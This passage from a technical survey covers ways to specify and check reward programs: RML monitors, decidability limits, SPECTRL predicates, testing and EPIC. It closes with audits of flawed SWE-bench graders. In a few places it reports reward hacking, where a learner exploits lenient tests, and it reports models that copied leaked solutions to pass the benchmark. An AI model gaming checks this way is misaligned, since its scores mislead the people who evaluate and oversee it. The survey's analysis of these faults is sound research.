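They also give a test for whether the top k items are enough. The test solves the task with the full stack, then checks whether all situations with the same top k items have the same value and the same best actions. This works only if the stack has a maximum size. The condition is also stricter than necessary. For example, two agents may be on the same square with the same top item, but one has three moves left and the other has nine. Their discounted values differ, although they should make the same move.

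In another test, an agent touched eight numbered balls and then had to reproduce the sequence of odd and even numbers in reverse. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the stack machine learned to do this consistently, but an agent with a recurrent neural network did not. The first agent had an advantage because its stack machine specified what to remember, while the recurrent network had to learn this from rewards.

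### Variables

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) can store values that appear during a run. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* tests this with a task in which square A displays a number N, and the agent then has to visit B and C once and D exactly N times. The specification stores the number as n and reduces it at each visit to D. As the agent moves, the monitor rewrites the specification to describe what remains to be done, and the agent observes the rewritten version.

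Agents with RML learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Agents with counting automata failed above 3, because their automata defined events only for the numbers 1 to 3. The designer could have added events for larger numbers, so the result shows that RML lets the designer write less, not that counting automata can't express the task. For N from 1 to 3, RML agents learned faster than ordinary Q-learning with a counting automaton, but more slowly than a version that also reused each experience for other counter values.

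With N fixed at 1, agents that could see the monitor's state learned to succeed within 1,000 episodes, even without intermediate rewards. Agents using RMLGym, an earlier system that hides this state, did not learn the task reliably.

The paper also claims an advantage for conditions such as "visit C if A appeared fewer than M times, otherwise visit D". RML needs one comparison, while the paper states that a counting automaton needs more states or counters as M grows. That seems too pessimistic, because one counter and a few states are enough. The automaton can set its counter to M − 1 at the first A and subtract 1 at each later A until it reaches zero. If the counter is zero when B appears, A has appeared at least M times.

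A monitor that stores values can have infinitely many states, in which case the usual convergence guarantees for tabular learning no longer apply. The experiments used small grids and finitely many monitor states. The paper leaves open which questions about RML specifications are decidable.

This also matters during a run, because the monitor is supposed to return "false" as soon as no continuation can satisfy the specification. It must therefore check at every step whether the task can still be done. If RML can express everything that two counters can, no algorithm will always return that verdict on time.

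### What Rice's theorem implies

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Two examples are "gives a positive reward to some trajectory" and "gives the same rewards as this other program".

Even if every reward program must finish its calculation, no algorithm can always tell whether reward is possible. For any program P, let the reward at step t be 1 if P stops within t steps and 0 otherwise. This reward program always returns an answer, but it gives a nonzero reward only if P eventually stops. An algorithm that could tell whether reward is possible would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

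Some checks remain possible despite the theorem. An algorithm can check a program's text, for example to confirm that it contains no loop. If the task has a deadline and finitely many possible events, a checker can in principle try every sequence of events, although five possible events at each of 40 steps already give about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences. An analyser can also answer "unknown" for some programs and be correct about the rest.

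Most importantly, people can prove facts about particular programs. This one pays for the first visit to the key:

```
paid := false
at each step:
    if at_key and not paid:
        reward 1
        paid := true
```

The total reward is always 1 if "paid" is true and 0 otherwise. This holds at the start. When the program gives the reward, "paid" changes from false to true and the total from 0 to 1, and at every other step neither changes. So the total never exceeds 1, however long the run lasts. The proof doesn't depend on how the program computes "at_key", as long as that test returns an answer and doesn't change "paid".

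### Predicates that hide a program

Jothimurugan and colleagues allow a SPECTRL predicate to be any function of the state. The agent can satisfy *achieve b* only if it can reach a state where b is true. If b is a thousand lines of code or a neural network, a single "achieve" clause can be as hard to analyse as a general program. The SPECTRL entries in the table of decidable questions therefore hold only if the predicates themselves can be analysed.

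This limits SPECTRL more than its simple grammar suggests. The grammar has no "not", so if every predicate were true at every step, a long enough run would satisfy any specification. A checker that treats predicates as independent labels will therefore never find an impossible task. For example, it will accept

*achieve at hazard ensuring avoid hazard,*

because it has no information that the two predicates exclude each other.

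A checker can prove that one specification implies another without knowing what their predicates compute, provided the implication holds for every assignment of true and false to those predicates. AutoSpec relies on this when it shrinks a target region, because "b, and inside this shape" implies b even if b is unreadable code. A reported counterexample is less reliable than such a proof, because it may require a combination of truth values that never occurs.

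The designer can get more complete answers by stating how predicates are related or by restricting them to simple shapes. For example, two rectangular regions overlap only if their ranges overlap along both axes, which takes a few comparisons to check. A camera classifier that detects "holding the key" can't be restricted this way, so the designer has to test it on examples, as with any other program.

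### Checking a general reward program

Ordinary testing runs the program on trajectories whose correct rewards are known. For the key-and-door task, these could include one that succeeds, one that crosses the hazard, and one that reaches the goal without the key. A tool can also generate random trajectories and check that each satisfies a rule such as "the total reward never exceeds 1". If 3,000 independent random trajectories all pass, the failure rate on trajectories generated the same way is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

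That figure doesn't apply during training, because a learner moves towards trajectories with high rewards. If a fault that affects one random run in a million gives a high reward, the learner can come to trigger it regularly.

Run-time monitoring checks trajectories as training produces them. A monitor can stop training if the reward for one event exceeds a limit, or if rewards rise while the score on a separate success test stays flat. A monitor can only detect violations that occur and that someone wrote a rule for.

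Bounded symbolic execution examines a program's branches without waiting for a run to reach them. It treats inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions along each path, and uses a solver to check whether they can all be true. Suppose a programming mistake gives a bonus reward when a 12-bit timer equals 4,095. Random timer values trigger it once in 4,096 tries on average, while the solver finds the value directly. But the number of paths grows quickly with the length of the run. Three independent yes-or-no branches per step give eight paths after one step and about a billion after ten, so the tool stops at a chosen depth and leaves longer runs unchecked.

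A proof can cover runs of any length, but a person usually has to supply a key formula, such as the relation between "paid" and the total reward. Schröer and Katoen rely on such formulas for their upper bounds on expected rewards, and note that it is undecidable whether a probabilistic program stops with probability 1.

To compare two reward functions, a designer can also estimate a distance from samples. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed such a measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first replaces each reward R with

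$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the states S and S′ and the action A are random draws from chosen distributions. This cancels any potential-based shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of steps, and defines the distance as

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0 means the sampled rewards agree up to shaping and a positive scale factor, and a correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.2. The method treats the reward function as a black box, so it works equally well for code and neural networks.

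The estimated distance depends on which steps are sampled. If two rewards differ only on the hazard square and no sampled step involves that square, the estimate is 0. The random draws can also pair states that never follow each other. A program that uses earlier events needs a record of them in the state, and may then receive combinations its programmer never considered.

### Audits of programmatic graders

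Two audits of coding benchmarks show how often carefully reviewed checking programs can be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a software fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of its 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

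| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| tests check for features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| other | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tests make problems harder to pass, so the sample probably has a larger share of flawed problems than the full benchmark. The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark if none of the others had flaws. Even 16% is surprisingly high, because three experts had already reviewed every problem to remove such flaws.

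The audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives a better estimate of how common flaws are, because it screened all 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all tasks), and engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit may have missed some flaws.

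*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Unsolvable tasks are only some of the broken ones, since a task whose tests are too lenient can still be solved. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the benchmark's creators had also used people to check the tests for relevance and reliability.

Lenient tests matter most for training because a learner can exploit them. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete solutions as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Models can also pass without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

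The audits examined programs that grade benchmarks, not rewards used in training, but they still show that expert review misses many faults in ordinary test code. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of problems.

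A more restricted language would not have prevented most of these faults. The test that requires "get_annotation" is a valid program that runs as written, but it does not match an English description. A finite automaton can have the same fault. A decidable check can compare two formal texts, but someone still has to compare one of them with what the user wants.

### Why designers still use general programs

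Many tasks need a general program to judge them. To grade a repaired piece of software, the checker has to run it, and to grade an algebra answer, it has to determine whether two differently written formulas are equal. A language that allows only named events and a fixed set of states could include these tests only as predicates, and the difficult part of the checking would then be in the predicates' code.

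A programmer who knows Python can also write a reward in it without learning a new grammar, and can find mistakes using debuggers, automated tests and version histories. Specialised notation introduces its own errors. For example, misplaced brackets in SPECTRL can make "avoid hazard" apply to only half the task.

A designer can combine a small task language with ordinary code, using the language for the order of events and the constraints, and the code for the predicates. A checker can then compare specifications or look for positive cycles, and the designer can test each predicate separately. Testing a predicate is simpler than testing a whole reward program, because a predicate takes a single state as input, while a reward program may need an entire trajectory.
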